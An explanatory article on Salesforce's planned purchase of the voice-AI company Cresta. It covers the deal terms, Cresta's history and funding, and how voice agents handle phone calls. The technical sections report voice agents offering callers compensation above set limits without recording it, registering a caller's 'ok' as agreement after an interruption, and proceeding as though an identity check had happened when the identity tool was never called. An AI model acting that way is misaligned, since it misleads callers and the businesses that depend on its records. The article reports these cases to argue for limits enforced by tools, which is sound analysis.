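# Salesforce's agreement to buy the voice AI company Cresta

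## What did Salesforce agree to in November 2026?

On November 2, 2026, the American software company Salesforce announced that it had signed a definitive agreement to buy Cresta, a private company in Sunnyvale, California. Cresta's software answers customers' phone calls and coaches the people who answer them. Salesforce plans to combine it with Service Cloud, its product for customer service departments, and expects to complete the purchase between February and April 2027. The deal has not closed as of early December 2026. Salesforce did not disclose a price. The reported price of $2.7 billion comes from *Salesforce Acquires Startup Cresta for $2.7 Billion*, a news report in The Information that cites one unnamed source.

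Salesforce, a San Francisco company led by its chair and chief executive Marc Benioff, sells software to other businesses by subscription. Its best-known product is customer relationship management (CRM) software, which stores a company's dealings with each of its customers. Salesforce trades on the New York Stock Exchange under the ticker CRM. In the three months to October 31, 2026, it had revenue of $11.6 billion, including $11.1 billion from subscriptions and support, according to Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026). It expects revenue of between $46.25 billion and $46.4 billion for the full fiscal year. The product lines relevant to Cresta are Service Cloud, which customer service departments use all day, and Agentforce, which is for building and running AI agents, programs that can carry out a customer's request by themselves.

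### One phone call, several systems

Suppose a traveler phones an airline to move a Friday flight to Sunday. The call goes to the airline's contact center, the part of the company (or of a contractor) that handles customers' calls and messages. A system called a contact-center platform carries the call, holds the traveler in a queue and routes the call to a representative who is free. Genesys, NICE, Five9 and Amazon sell such platforms. Contact centers have traditionally called representatives "agents", which has become confusing now that software suppliers use the same word for their programs.

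The representative opens the traveler's record in the CRM and might see that the traveler is a frequent flyer whose last flight the airline canceled. The booking is usually in a separate reservation system. The representative changes it there, explains the fare difference, takes the payment and leaves a note in the CRM for whoever speaks to the traveler next.

An AI agent could do much of this without the representative. It is software built on a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to understand and produce language) that can work through a task in several steps and take actions in other systems. In a chat window, it would ask for the booking reference, look up the fare rules, offer the Sunday flights and then make the change. An older chatbot would typically have sent the traveler a link to the rebooking page instead of making the change itself. A voice agent is an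 AI agent that works through spoken conversation, usually over the phone, where callers may mumble, change their minds or talk over the reply.

Cresta sells voice agents as well as software for the calls that people still take. With real-time guidance, the software listens to the call between the traveler and the airline's representative and suggests what the representative could say or do next.

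In this example, Salesforce's software holds the customer's record, Cresta's software takes part in the conversation, and another supplier's platform carries the call. Under the agreement, Salesforce would own both the record software and the conversation software. Dina (2026), in *Salesforce to buy voice AI start-up Cresta for a reported $2.7bn*, reported for the news site The Next Web that Salesforce had announced it aims to link each conversation to the customer's history and to the outcome, which it lists as resolution, retention and revenue. For the airline, this would presumably mean that the voice agent has the details of the canceled flight when the traveler calls, and that there is a record afterwards of whether the traveler flew on Sunday, phoned again or went to a competitor.

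Salesforce said in a press announcement that, after the deal closes, Cresta will continue to support the contact-center and telephony platforms its customers use today. An airline that runs Cresta on another supplier's platform should therefore not have to replace that platform. This is a statement of intent, and customers would need it in their contracts to rely on it.

Much of the rest of the announcement is Salesforce's description of what it is buying. According to Dina, Salesforce says that Cresta's voice agents handle complex calls from start to finish and cope with interruptions, and that Marriott, Comcast and Alaska Airlines use them "at enterprise scale". Kishan Chetan, who runs both Agentforce and Service Cloud, said that voice is "where service is hardest to get right". Ping Wu, Cresta's chief executive, said the sale would let Cresta realize its "full vision at scale". The customer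 names can be checked and are fairly strong evidence that the product is in use, since large companies do not usually let a supplier use their names for a product they have not deployed. The phrase "enterprise scale" is much weaker evidence because it has no number attached, and it could describe an airline that sends a tenth of its calls to the software or one that sends nearly all of them.

### From signing to closing

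A definitive agreement is the full, binding contract for a purchase. It often replaces a letter of intent, most of which is not legally binding. After signing, the seller generally cannot accept a better offer, and the buyer cannot withdraw because it has changed its mind. Both must complete the sale once the contract's conditions are met. The contract usually also sets the price and form of payment, limits what the seller may do with its business before closing, and sets a date after which either side can withdraw if the deal has not closed.

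Signing the agreement does not transfer ownership. Until the deal closes, Cresta's shareholders own the company, its managers run it, and its revenue stays out of Salesforce's accounts. Informatica, a data management company that Salesforce has already finished buying, contributed $470 million to Salesforce's revenue in the quarter to October 31, according to Xinhua, while Cresta contributed nothing. Headlines tend to blur this distinction. The Information's headline describes Salesforce as acquiring Cresta, although the article correctly says that Salesforce announced plans to do so.

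The time between signing an agreement and completing the purchase varies a lot, even for one buyer in one year. Salesforce (2026) signed an agreement to buy Listen Labs, which makes customer research software, on September 29 and completed the purchase 34 days later, on November 2, the same day it announced the Cresta agreement. For Contentful, which manages the content of websites and apps, Salesforce (2026) signed on June 1 and completed the purchase 92 days later, on September 1.

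Salesforce expects to close the Cresta deal in the first quarter of its fiscal year 2028. It names each fiscal year after the calendar year in which it ends. Fiscal 2026 ended on January 31, 2026 (Salesforce, 2026), and *Form 10-Q* (2026), its quarterly report to the US securities regulator, gives April 30 as the end of the next quarter. The first quarter of fiscal 2028 therefore runs from February 1 to April 30, 2027.

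| Salesforce's fiscal quarter | Calendar dates | Stage of the Cresta deal |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter, fiscal 2027 | August 1 to October 31, 2026 | None announced |
| Fourth quarter, fiscal 2027 | November 1, 2026 to January 31, 2027 | Agreement announced November 2 |
| First quarter, fiscal 2028 | February 1 to April 30, 2027 | Expected closing |

Salesforce therefore expects the deal to close between 91 and 179 days after the announcement. Even the early end of that range is about as long as the Contentful deal took. The closing depends on regulatory approvals, according to Dina, and on "customary closing conditions", according to EconoTimes' *Salesforce Agrees to Buy Cresta, Which Makes Voice-Focused Customer Experience Software* (2026). The expected date is a forecast, and either company could be wrong about it without breaking the contract.

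Salesforce announced the agreement on November 2, the first working day after its third quarter ended on October 31. *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter* (Wheatley, 2026) mistakenly lists Cresta among the deals announced during the third quarter, alongside the marketing software company Braze, whose agreement Salesforce announced on October 20. The error is minor, but it could mislead someone reading the accounts, because Salesforce's third-quarter figures include no revenue from Cresta and no payment for it. If the schedule holds, the revenue forecast for fiscal 2027 also includes nothing from Cresta, because that year ends one day before the earliest expected closing.

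### Where the $2.7 billion comes from

Valida Pau and Kevin McLaughlin reported the price for The Information and attributed it to "a person familiar with the deal". The source could be someone at Salesforce or Cresta, an investor or an adviser, each with different reasons to talk and different knowledge of the contract. In the same report, they noted that Salesforce had not disclosed a price.

Other outlets then repeated the number, but all of their coverage relies on one source. The Agile Brand Guide's *Salesforce to Acquire Voice AI Provider Cresta* (2026) noted that Salesforce had given no price and described the $2.7 billion as reported. Dina credited The Information and added that The Next Web had not independently verified the figure. By December 2, Wheatley, writing for the technology news site SiliconANGLE, was giving $2.7 billion as the price without attribution. Wheatley's figure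 links to SiliconANGLE's own story of November 3, which had called it "reported".

A company filing would settle the matter, but neither Xinhua nor Wheatley cites one for the price. Salesforce published its third-quarter results on December 2, and Xinhua's report on them does not mention Cresta. Confirmation is most likely to come in the Form 10-Q for the quarter that ended on October 31, because companies use the form's "subsequent events" note to describe significant deals signed after the quarter ends. The next good opportunity would come after the deal closes, since a buyer normally breaks down in its accounts what it paid for a large acquisition. If the deal closes between February and April 2027, Salesforce would probably publish that breakdown around the end of May.

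Salesforce did not disclose the price it agreed to pay for Cresta, which is not suspicious in itself. When a company buys a listed one, the shareholders must know what they are being offered, so the terms for Braze are public: $47.50 in cash for each Class A share, as EconoTimes reported. Cresta has no public shareholders. US rules require a listed buyer to report an agreement promptly if it is material to the buyer's business, but a company of Salesforce's size can judge that even a fairly large purchase is not material. Salesforce did state a price of about $3.6 billion when it agreed in June to buy another private company, Fin, which makes AI agents for customer service and was formerly called Intercom (Salesforce, 2026). It is unclear why Salesforce disclosed the price for Fin but not for Cresta.

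Even if the $2.7 billion figure is exactly right, it is unclear what it covers. The $5.66 billion that EconoTimes gives for Braze is an enterprise value, which adds the company's debts and subtracts its cash, so it differs from what shareholders receive. The Fin price was "subject to customary purchase price adjustments", which usually account for the company's cash and debt on the closing day. The Cresta figure could be an enterprise value or a price subject to such adjustments. It could also include retention pay, which employees get only if they stay for a set time after the sale. Retention pay can be a substantial part of the total when the company being bought is an AI company.

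No one has disclosed whether Salesforce will pay in cash, its own shares or a mixture. Salesforce's shares fell by more than 10% in after-hours trading on December 2, Wheatley reported. If the contract promises Cresta's owners a fixed number of Salesforce shares, a fall like that makes the deal worth less to them than when they signed, but it wouldn't affect a cash payment.

The companies also have not said whether the contract includes a break fee, which one side would pay the other if the deal collapsed for reasons set out in the contract. A large fee payable by Salesforce would suggest that Cresta's owners had worried about approvals and bargained for protection. Neither company gave Cresta's revenue with the announcement, and Cresta, as a private company, does not have to publish accounts. The usual first test of a software price is to divide it by the seller's yearly revenue, but outsiders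 cannot do that here because the price is uncertain and the revenue is undisclosed.

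## What is Cresta and what does it sell?

Cresta grew out of research at Stanford University's AI Lab, where Zayd Enam was working on a doctorate under Sebastian Thrun, the founder of Google's research laboratory X. Enam met Tim Shi at Stanford, and according to Contrary Research, both dropped out to start the company, with Thrun as the third co-founder. TechRound's *Zayd Enam, Founder at Cresta* dates the research to 2016. Investors first backed Cresta in June 2017, which fits The Information's description of the company as nine years old.

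Enam originally researched how to automate repetitive office work, such as answering emails. Vanian (2020) reported in the Fortune article *Founder of Google's Moonshot Factory and Udacity makes a big new bet* that Thrun suggested a narrower problem that businesses would pay to solve, and that they chose sales. Cresta's software searched a company's past conversations for the phrases its best salespeople used before a successful sale, then prompted everyone else to use them. If a customer asked a home improvement store about kitchen sinks, the software might prompt the representative to ask about tiles. When Cresta launched the product in February 2020, Enam said that new representatives took seven months to get up to speed and stayed for only eleven months on average. By those figures, an employer gets about four months of full performance from each hire, so software that shortens the learning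 period could be worth a lot.

Sales were slow at first. Dozens of companies turned Cresta down, and Enam eventually took an internship at the financial software company Intuit to try the product there. Intuit became a customer five months later, according to Contrary Research. Cresta had only 30 employees when it launched, and Salesforce had already announced a competing tool. Ben Horowitz of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an early investor, told Vanian that extra sales would matter more to a customer than "the comfort of knowing I bought it from Marc Benioff", who runs Salesforce.

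Ping Wu, the current chief executive, joined from Google in the summer of 2021 to run engineering and product. According to TMCnet (2021), Wu had co-founded Google's Contact Center AI business in 2017 and overseen Dialogflow, a tool for building chatbots and phone bots, as well as Google's translation and speech products for businesses. Wu became interim chief executive in February 2023 and took the job permanently that May, when Enam was already moving into an advisory role. Cresta said Enam had asked the board to bring in an experienced leader, but Stephen (2023), in *Cresta Selects AI Heavyweight as New CEO*, found the reason for the change unclear.

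### Funding and revenue

Cresta has raised more than $270 million in five rounds.

| Date | Round | Amount raised | Lead investor | Valuation after the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 27, 2017 | Seed | $6.1 million | Not stated | $20.5 million (estimate) |
| February 3, 2020 | Series A | $16.8 million | Andreessen Horowitz | $122 million (estimate) |
| March 31, 2021 | Series B | $50 million | Sequoia Capital | $392 million (estimate) |
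| March 17, 2022 | Series C | $80 million | Tiger Global | $1.6 billion (Cresta's figure) |
| November 19, 2024 | Series D | $125 million | World Innovation Lab and QIA | $747 million (estimate) |

The estimates, and the amounts for the first two rounds, come from Forge Global's *Cresta stock*. Forge Global runs a marketplace for shares in private companies and estimates valuations from the certificates of incorporation that companies file. Its figures look reasonable where they can be checked. Cresta (2022) said the Series C had quadrupled its value in a year, which implies a value of about $400 million in 2021.

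Cresta announced its Series D in 2024 without giving a valuation. The round was led by a venture firm with offices in California and Tokyo and by Qatar's sovereign wealth fund. If Forge Global is right, the company had lost more than half its value since 2022, and the price of a new share had fallen by two-thirds, from $13.59 to $4.51. But Cresta said that its annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of the subscriptions in force, had nearly quadrupled in two years while its number of customers nearly doubled, so the average customer was paying about twice as much. The valuation probably fell mostly because investors had paid very high prices for software companies in 2021 and early 2022 and then stopped.

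For years Cresta described its revenue only in multiples like these. Cresta (2026) gave the first absolute figure on April 30, 2026, saying that annual recurring revenue had passed $100 million. Axios (2026) reported the same number, but got it from the company. This is the closest thing to a public revenue figure, and it was six months old when Salesforce announced the deal. Also on April 30, Cresta named Doug Leone of Sequoia Capital as chairman, a post that Thrun had held in the early years.

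### From helping representatives to answering calls

Cresta's founders presented the company as an alternative to automation. Enam, Shi and Thrun wrote in *A Letter from Our Founders* that AI could improve people's work "instead of replacing them". The distinction may never have been that sharp. *The creator of Google’s self-driving car project is now working to automate*, a Cresta article from before the launch, describes Thrun as working to automate sales chats.

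The early product seems to have been mainly for typed conversations, since Cresta (2021) launched a separate version for phone calls in March 2021. A year later the company listed three products, one each for representatives, their managers and executives. None of them answered customers without a person. By November 2024 Cresta was selling a single platform for "human and AI agents" and planned to spend part of the Series D on what QIA (2024) called "the next generation of virtual agents", which suggests that an earlier generation already existed. Forge Global's *Cresta IPO* lists an apparently later announcement of new capabilities for an AI agent that works across voice and digital channels. So Cresta probably began selling software that handles some conversations without a representative at some point between March 2022 and November 2024, and this software was central to its plans by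 the end of that period.

Better language models are probably the main reason the change was possible. Older phone bots, including many that companies built with tools like Dialogflow, relied on designers to list the requests a caller might make and script a conversation for each. A language model can handle requests and wording that the designers didn't anticipate.

Speed was the other obstacle. In an interview for Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Will Create Abundance and Transform Customer Experience*, Wu discussed how to reduce latency (the delay before the software replies) and coordinate more than 20 models during a live call. Cresta had some practice at this, because real-time guidance also has to interpret speech as it happens. Sacra's *Cresta AI* puts the delay for guidance at under 200 milliseconds. Guidance is easier, though, because a representative can ignore a late suggestion, while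 a caller hears silence when a voice agent is late.

The approach Wu described to Sequoia Capital, one of Cresta's investors, is to automate the work that is ready for it and help people with the rest. This is also convenient for Cresta, which sells products for both.

### One call through the whole product range

Suppose an airline has bought every Cresta product, and a traveler phones to move a Friday flight to Sunday.

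The voice agent, which Cresta sells as AI Agent, answers the call and rebooks the flight. The traveler then asks the airline to pay for a hotel night after the earlier cancellation. The airline does not let software decide such claims, so the voice agent transfers the traveler to a representative.

A product called Agent Assist now shows the representative suggestions while the traveler is talking, perhaps a reminder to ask for the hotel receipt. A component called Knowledge Assist looks up the airline's compensation rules, so the representative doesn't have to search for them while the traveler waits. When the call ends, another component drafts the summary that the representative would otherwise type.

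Cresta Quality Management then scores the calls automatically. In most contact centers, supervisors have traditionally listened to a small sample of calls and marked them against a checklist. Dina reports that Cresta's platform analyzes every interaction. The airline gains mostly in coverage, since a representative who handles a thousand calls a month is no longer scored on only five of them.

Cresta Insights and AI Analyst look for patterns across many calls. A manager might learn that hundreds of travelers asked about hotel costs that week, and that most had been on the same canceled flight. In July, Cresta (2026) announced a major expansion of Insights' "agentic" capabilities. Suppliers generally use "agentic" to describe software that can work through a question in several steps by itself.

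Cresta Coach uses the results to train people. If the representative often forgets to mention the fare difference, a supervisor can see this and help them improve. This is close to Cresta's original idea from 2020, when its software identified each representative's strengths and weaknesses and gave advice during conversations.

The last product tests the voice agent, and the airline would want to use it before any traveler called. According to Dina, Salesforce says the platform does this testing, but there is little public detail on how. Companies in the industry commonly have a second program play many different callers, then check what the voice agent did. The hotel claim could be one of the test cases.

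### The same standard for people and software

Salesforce also says the platform holds representatives and voice agents to the same quality standard. Dina reports the claim but doesn't list the data that representatives and agents share or the measures that make up the standard, so what follows is partly inference from the products.

The simplest version would put the transcripts of both halves of the traveler's call in one place and score them against one checklist. The checklist would cover whether the voice agent or the representative confirmed the traveler's identity, gave the correct rule and solved the problem. The airline could add outcomes, such as whether the traveler had to phone again. The checklist would probably come largely from the airline, since Cresta's coaching software has used its clients' existing quality guidelines from the start. Sharing the data could also help with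 instructing and testing the voice agent, because the best representatives' conversations are well suited to both.

This would be useful to an airline deciding which calls to automate. But equal scores would not show that the software is as good as the staff. The voice agent keeps the simple rebookings and passes angry callers and unusual cases to staff, so its average score should be higher even if it is worse at any given task. A fair comparison needs calls of the same kind, preferably assigned at random. Cresta also has a conflict of interest when its software scores its own voice agent, so a careful customer would have its own staff score a sample of the same calls.

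### Customers and partners

Salesforce names Marriott, Comcast and Alaska Airlines as customers for the voice agents. In April 2026, Cresta named United Airlines, Cox Communications and Marriott as users of its platform without saying which products each had bought, so some may use only the guidance and scoring for staff. Earlier announcements named Intuit, Hilton, CarMax and Porsche. CarMax and Porsche (through its venture arm) are also investors in Cresta, so they are less independent as references.

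A full account of a deployment would include which product the customer uses, for which calls and since when, and what changed. The closest example is Brinks Home, a home security company. Cresta said in 2024 that Brinks Home had combined real-time guidance with automated scoring and coaching, and Brinks Home's chief executive, William Niles, said that call transfers had dropped from 30% to 8%. This account leaves out how long the change took and what else the company did at the time. It is also about software that helps human agents, and Niles spoke of Cresta's virtual agents as something Brinks Home was going to use. Salesforce gave no comparable account for Marriott, Comcast or Alaska Airlines.

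Cresta depends on other suppliers to carry the calls. Andreessen Horowitz gave this as a reason to invest, because customers could keep their existing contact-center software, which made Cresta quicker to install (*Investing in Cresta*, 2021). Two of the big platform companies, Genesys and Five9, bought shares in the Series C, as did Zoom. Cresta's announcement quoted Five9's chief executive at the time, Rowan Trollope, on working with partners that build on Five9's platform. Five9 said in the same statement that it was also investing in its own AI products, so these companies were partners and competitors from the beginning.

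Other partners help to sell and install the software. In June 2026 Telus Digital, the technology services unit of the Canadian phone company Telus, began offering Cresta to its business customers. The customers sign a contract with Cresta for the software and work with Telus Digital on deployment, integration and staff changes, according to Telecompaper's *Telus Digital offers Cresta customer experience AI platform*. Cresta has a similar partnership with Firstsource, an Indian outsourcing company. Both partners also run contact centers for other companies. They have the relationships and staff to get Cresta into large companies, but if the voice agents work well, the partners' clients will need fewer of the representatives they supply.

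## How does an AI voice agent handle a phone call?

Most voice agents are chains of separate models. One model turns the caller's speech into text, a language model writes a reply, and another model reads the reply aloud. Twilio, which sells calling and messaging software, describes this as the most common design in *A Guide to Core Latency in AI Voice Agents (Cascaded Edition)*. The newer alternative is a single speech-to-speech model, which takes in audio and produces audio.

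Cresta has said it uses a chain. Its article *Engineering for Real-Time Voice Agent Latency* explains that its engineers did not yet find speech-to-speech models "controllable enough for enterprise use cases". Cartesia, which makes speech synthesis software, confirms that it supplies the voice for Cresta's AI Agent. The article is undated, but the newest language model it mentions is GPT-5, so Cresta probably wrote it before the speech-to-speech models of mid-2026 came out and may have changed its mind since.

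### From the caller's question to the spoken reply

Suppose the traveler from the earlier example asks the airline's voice agent, "Can I fly on Sunday instead?" The phone network delivers the sound as a stream of short pieces, typically 20 milliseconds (ms) each. Cresta has little control over this stage because it must connect to whatever phone system the airline already uses. Software then removes echo and background noise.

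Speech recognition starts while the traveler is still talking. *Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the recognizer produces provisional text, revises it as more sound arrives, and sends only the final version to the language model. Qiu and colleagues work at Salesforce's AI research group, so Salesforce already knew how to build a basic voice agent before it agreed to buy Cresta.

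The software also has to detect when the traveler has finished speaking. The simplest method is to wait for a fixed period of silence. Cresta found that 600 ms was the bare minimum, and even then its voice agents often cut in on callers who paused while spelling out a number. A longer wait would prevent some of these interruptions but slow down every reply. More advanced detectors also use the words or the sound of the voice. For example, "Can I fly on Sunday instead?" is probably complete, while "My booking reference is K, seven" probably isn't. Cresta says such detectors can cut response times to under 300 ms in common cases, and that the voice agent should wait longer when a caller is spelling something out.

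These detectors make mistakes too. *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta et al., 2026) tested three voice agents that negotiate freight rates. In 31% of one agent's replies, the detector wrongly classified the caller's turn as unfinished, and the agent waited about 2.5 seconds instead of its usual 0.6.

When the caller's turn ends, the language model receives the conversation so far, the airline's instructions and a list of tools, which are functions it can call in other systems. If it needs no tool, it starts writing its reply immediately. A buffer collects the text and passes each full sentence to speech synthesis while the model writes the next one, so the caller can hear the first sentence before the rest of the reply is written.

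A question about Sunday flights needs a tool, so the language model runs twice. It first picks the flight search and fills in the route and date. When the reservation system returns the results, the model runs again to write the reply. *Hiding Tool Latency in On-Device Cascaded Voice Agent through Speculative Execution* (2026) proposes saving time by starting the lookup before speech recognition has finished. Cresta suggests the simpler step of fetching information that every call needs, such as the customer's record, when the call begins. If a lookup is slow, the voice agent can tell the caller that it is still looking.

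### How long the caller waits

Qiu and colleagues report that their voice agent produces its first audio in 755 ms. That time covers the language model's first output, the rest of its first sentence, and speech synthesis. It excludes the 700 ms of silence that the system waits for before replying, which a caller would notice.

The budget below adds the silence back. It also includes the time one lookup took in the freight test and the high end of Cresta's estimates for audio processing and the extra delay of a phone line. Speech recognition takes about another 337 ms, but it can finish during the silence, so it doesn't add to the wait.

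| Stage | Time (ms) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Extra delay of a phone line over a web connection | 300 | Cresta |
| Removing echo and noise | 50 | Cresta |
| Waiting for silence | 700 | Qiu and colleagues |
| First output from the language model | 296 | Qiu and colleagues |
| Rest of the first sentence | 143 | Qiu and colleagues |
| First audio from speech synthesis | 316 | Qiu and colleagues |
| Total without a lookup | 1,805 | Sum |
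| One lookup | about 1,000 | Popoca Moran and colleagues |
| Total with a lookup | about 2,800 | Sum |

This total looks realistic. Popoca Moran and colleagues played recorded callers to their voice agents and timed the replies from the caller's end. The faster of their two chains took a median of 1,807 ms without a lookup and 2,811 ms with one. The close match is partly coincidence, since their audio never crossed the phone network and their components were different, but a wait of roughly two to three seconds seems about right for an ordinary setup. They also found that the software's own latency reports were 9% too low for one chain and 22% too low for the other, mostly because the reports left out the time the audio spent traveling. An airline comparing suppliers therefore has reason to ask when each one starts and stops timing.

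People reply much faster. *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language* (Levinson and Torreira, 2015) puts the usual gap between speakers at around 200 ms. People need more than 600 ms to prepare even one word, so they must start planning their answer before the other person has finished. *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations* cites a comparison of ten languages in which replies to yes-or-no questions took 208 ms on average, ranging from 7 ms in Japanese to 469 ms in Danish. The wait in the budget is nearly nine times the ten-language average, even without a lookup.

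People also read meaning into long gaps. Levinson and Torreira report that gaps of 700 ms or more tend to come before unwelcome answers, such as refusals. In one recorded phone call, a man asked whether someone would be in the office on Monday, heard two seconds of silence and answered himself, "Probably not." A traveler who asks for a hotel refund might take a voice agent's delay as a sign of refusal, although callers who know they are talking to software may allow it more time.

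Cresta says that the experience can get worse quickly once latency passes about 1.5 seconds, and the total here is over that limit. Shortening the silence that the detector needs would reduce the total most. A detector that needed 300 ms of silence instead of 700 would bring the total without a lookup down to about 1.4 seconds.

### One speech model instead of a chain

OpenAI began selling its speech-to-speech model GPT-Live-1 to developers in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026), the model can listen and speak at the same time and hand reasoning and lookups to a separate text model. An airline using it would still have a second model search for flights and change the booking.

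The freight test found little difference in speed between the faster chain and GPT-Live, even though GPT-Live is a single model with no handoffs between recognition, language and speech. GPT-Live's median wait for a proper answer was 2,445 ms, against 2,616 ms for the chain, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. The chain was faster when no lookup was needed. OpenAI's published figure for GPT-Live is about 0.8 seconds, but the test found that this omits roughly 1.4 seconds that the audio spends in the network and in OpenAI's service. GPT-Live made its first sound about half a second earlier than the chain, often with a filler such as "let me check", which could be why it feels quicker than it is.

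Speech-to-speech models have a clearer advantage in tone of voice. A chain turns speech into text, and NVIDIA's *Which speech AI models have been validated for deployment* notes that this removes timing, hesitation and overlap. If the traveler says "fine" in an irritated voice, the language model in a chain typically receives only the word. *One model talks another one thinks* reports that human raters preferred GPT-Live-1's conversation to that of OpenAI's earlier voice mode about three-quarters of the time. But the earlier mode was a turn-based speech model, so the result does not show that people prefer GPT-Live to a good chain.

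Prices are harder to compare because suppliers charge for different things. GPT-Live costs $0.05 a minute, excluding the text model and tools, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Live 1*. OpenAI's transcription model, which could be the first stage of a chain, costs $0.017 a minute, according to *GPT-Live-Transcribe*. The chain also needs speech synthesis, so its voice layer would be cheaper than GPT-Live if synthesis cost less than $0.033 per minute of call. However, a chain uses its language model for every reply, while GPT-Live can handle small talk without calling the text model. The difference is probably a few cents a minute either way, which is small compared with a representative's pay.

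Cresta said it chose a chain for control, and the freight test partly supports that reason. A chain produces its reply as text, which other software can check before the caller hears it. GPT-Live also supplies transcripts, but it can start speaking before a lookup has returned. In 61 of 77 calls, it offered the caller compensation that it had not recorded through the proper tool. The two chains did this in 16 and 20 calls. In one call, GPT-Live offered 24,000 pesos after the pricing tool had rejected the amounts it submitted, although the limit was 21,000.

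On the other hand, the chains were much worse at understanding sums of money. They got about 13% of the amounts wrong, against 3% for GPT-Live, even though their error rate across all words was only 5% to 6%. When the caller said "eighteen thousand... no, eighteen thousand five hundred", the chains' recognizer usually dropped the "five hundred", and the language model carried on with 18,000. Because the mistake is in the transcript itself, someone checking the call later would have to listen to the recording to find it.

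The test used one speaker, one language and default settings, so the exact percentages may not apply to Cresta. But it suggests that the only thing a chain makes easier to check is what the software said, and that Cresta's case for the design is weaker than it was before GPT-Live.

### Interruptions and "mm-hm"

While the voice agent is listing Sunday's morning flights, the traveler might say, "No, in the evening." The agent should stop talking at once. In the system that *TASTE2* (2026) describes, a detector reacts to the sound of a voice without waiting for a transcript. The system then stops generating speech, discards any audio it has not played, and reconnects the speech generator for the next turn. It has to discard the audio because speech synthesis can run 10 to 20 times faster than playback, so much of the old reply may already be waiting to play.

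A television or another person in the room can set off the same detector. *FireRedChat* (2025) calls these errors false barge-ins, and its system reduces them with a detector tuned to the main speaker's voice. This tuning doesn't help with backchannels, which are sounds like "mm-hm" that come from the main speaker but usually mean "go on".

In the freight test, the two chains stopped talking at 47 of 50 backchannels, and they often went on as if the caller had answered a question. In 5 of 30 calls, a chain registered an agreement right after the caller said "ok" or something similar while it was talking. GPT-Live never did this in its 15 calls. It stopped at 20 of 29 backchannels, but it also paused at 13 of 29 comparable moments when the caller was silent, so the backchannels may not have caused all of those stops. The software behind both chains has settings that might help, but the researchers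 did not test them. One ignores interruptions below a minimum number of words, but it would also ignore a caller who said only "no".

One of those calls shows why conversations need to be logged carefully. The voice agent had started to offer an amount, "sixteen...", when the caller said "Ok". The agent stopped speaking and registered an agreement at 16,500 pesos. The caller had heard only the beginning of the message, but the log contained all of the planned text, which ended by asking whether the caller accepted the amount and conditions. In the log, the "Ok" came right after that question and looked like consent.

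The obvious fix is to cut the log where playback stopped. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) uses an approximate version in its test system, which spreads the text across the audio in proportion to its length and drops the rest of the reply when the caller interrupts. GPT-Live also supplies start and end times for each word, which could make the cut more precise. An airline would need something like this to show that a traveler had heard the fare difference before agreeing to it.

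### Why the phone is harder than chat

A standard phone line carries 8,000 sound samples a second, which leaves out everything above 4,000 hertz. Much of the difference between "f" and "s" is above that limit. "B", "D" and "P" are also easy to confuse, which is a problem for booking references and spelled names. In a chat, the traveler types the reference and can see any mistake on the screen. The phone network also adds delay. *Building voice AI that can keep up with real conversations*, from Cisco's communications business Webex, points out that web demonstrations avoid this delay and have better sound, so a buyer should test a voice agent over a real phone line.

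Ray and colleagues tested voice agents on simulated calls with street noise, lost audio, coughs and a range of accents. Most of these researchers work at Sierra, a company that also sells AI customer service agents. Identity checks were the main bottleneck, because the agents got names and email addresses wrong even when callers spelled them letter by letter, and then could not do anything else on the account. Accents made one supplier's agent much less successful but hardly affected another's. The tests used models from late 2025 and early 2026, and *DuplexWorld* (2026) describes voice agents as having become far more capable since then. These errors are probably less common now, but a bad line still removes information that the software needs.

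Some recognizers accept a list of words to expect, such as the airline's destinations. Otherwise, the main remedy is for the voice agent to read important details back and wait for the caller to confirm them, which takes time. The agent also has to limit how much it presents at once. A traveler can scan eight flights on a screen but would struggle to remember them from a phone call, so the agent should offer two or three and then ask which one the caller prefers.

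### Identity checks and limits on what the software can do

Before changing a booking, the voice agent has to check who is calling. It can ask for a name and booking reference, then call a tool that compares them with the airline's records. The language model may carry on as though the check had happened when it hasn't.

Cresta describes this problem in a voice agent for a loan company. The agent was supposed to verify a caller's identity before revealing how much they owed. A language model graded transcripts of test calls and passed 94% of them. Cresta then added a check of whether the agent had called the identity tool, and the pass rate fell to 71%. In many of the failed calls, the conversation only sounded as if verification had taken place. A safer design would also have the account system withhold the balance until it received a valid result from the identity tool, so that the rule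 did not depend on the language model.

The same approach works for spending limits. In the freight test, only the pricing tool contained the maximum price, and the language model received only a result showing whether an amount was acceptable. An airline could cap hotel refunds this way. But the tool controls only what the software records or pays, so a voice agent can still promise a caller more, as GPT-Live did with its 24,000 pesos.

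Cresta controls what the voice agent says with guardrails, which are additional models that look for problems such as a request for financial advice. They run alongside the main language model and can interrupt its reply. To avoid adding latency, Cresta lets the reply start without waiting for them, so a caller could hear the beginning of an answer that a guardrail then cuts off.

Interruptions can also be risky during a transaction. If the traveler speaks while a payment is going through and the software sends the request again, some systems would charge the card twice. Cresta's engineers suggest blocking interruptions during such a step when the system receiving the request can't handle repeats safely.

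### Passing the call to a person

A voice agent should transfer the call when the caller asks for a person, and usually when the caller is upset, the request is unusual or the software lacks permission to act. Cresta's *Best Practices for AI to Human Agent Handoffs* (Mychal, 2026) recommends giving the representative the transcript and a summary, the customer's CRM record, the reason for the transfer, a list of what the voice agent has already tried, and the result of the identity check. Otherwise the caller has to explain everything again.

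Reading a transcript takes too long when a caller is waiting, so the representative may instead hear a whisper, a short private summary played before the caller joins. Twilio's *AI to human handoff* describes how the call can stay open throughout when using its own products. Cresta can also stay connected after the transfer and give the representative real-time guidance if the phone system uses a conference-style transfer, but a direct transfer removes Cresta from the call.

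Smart Customer Service's *Cresta Launches Agent Operations Center* reports that supervisors can watch several live calls at once, tell the voice agent what to do, send the caller a message through it, or force a transfer.

Even good context transfer passes on mistakes. If speech recognition got the travel date wrong, the summary will probably repeat the error, and a busy representative may trust it. Skipping a second identity check saves time, but it is safe only if the first one happened. The representative should confirm the details where a mistake would matter most, even if the traveler has to repeat one or two of them.

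### Testing with simulated callers

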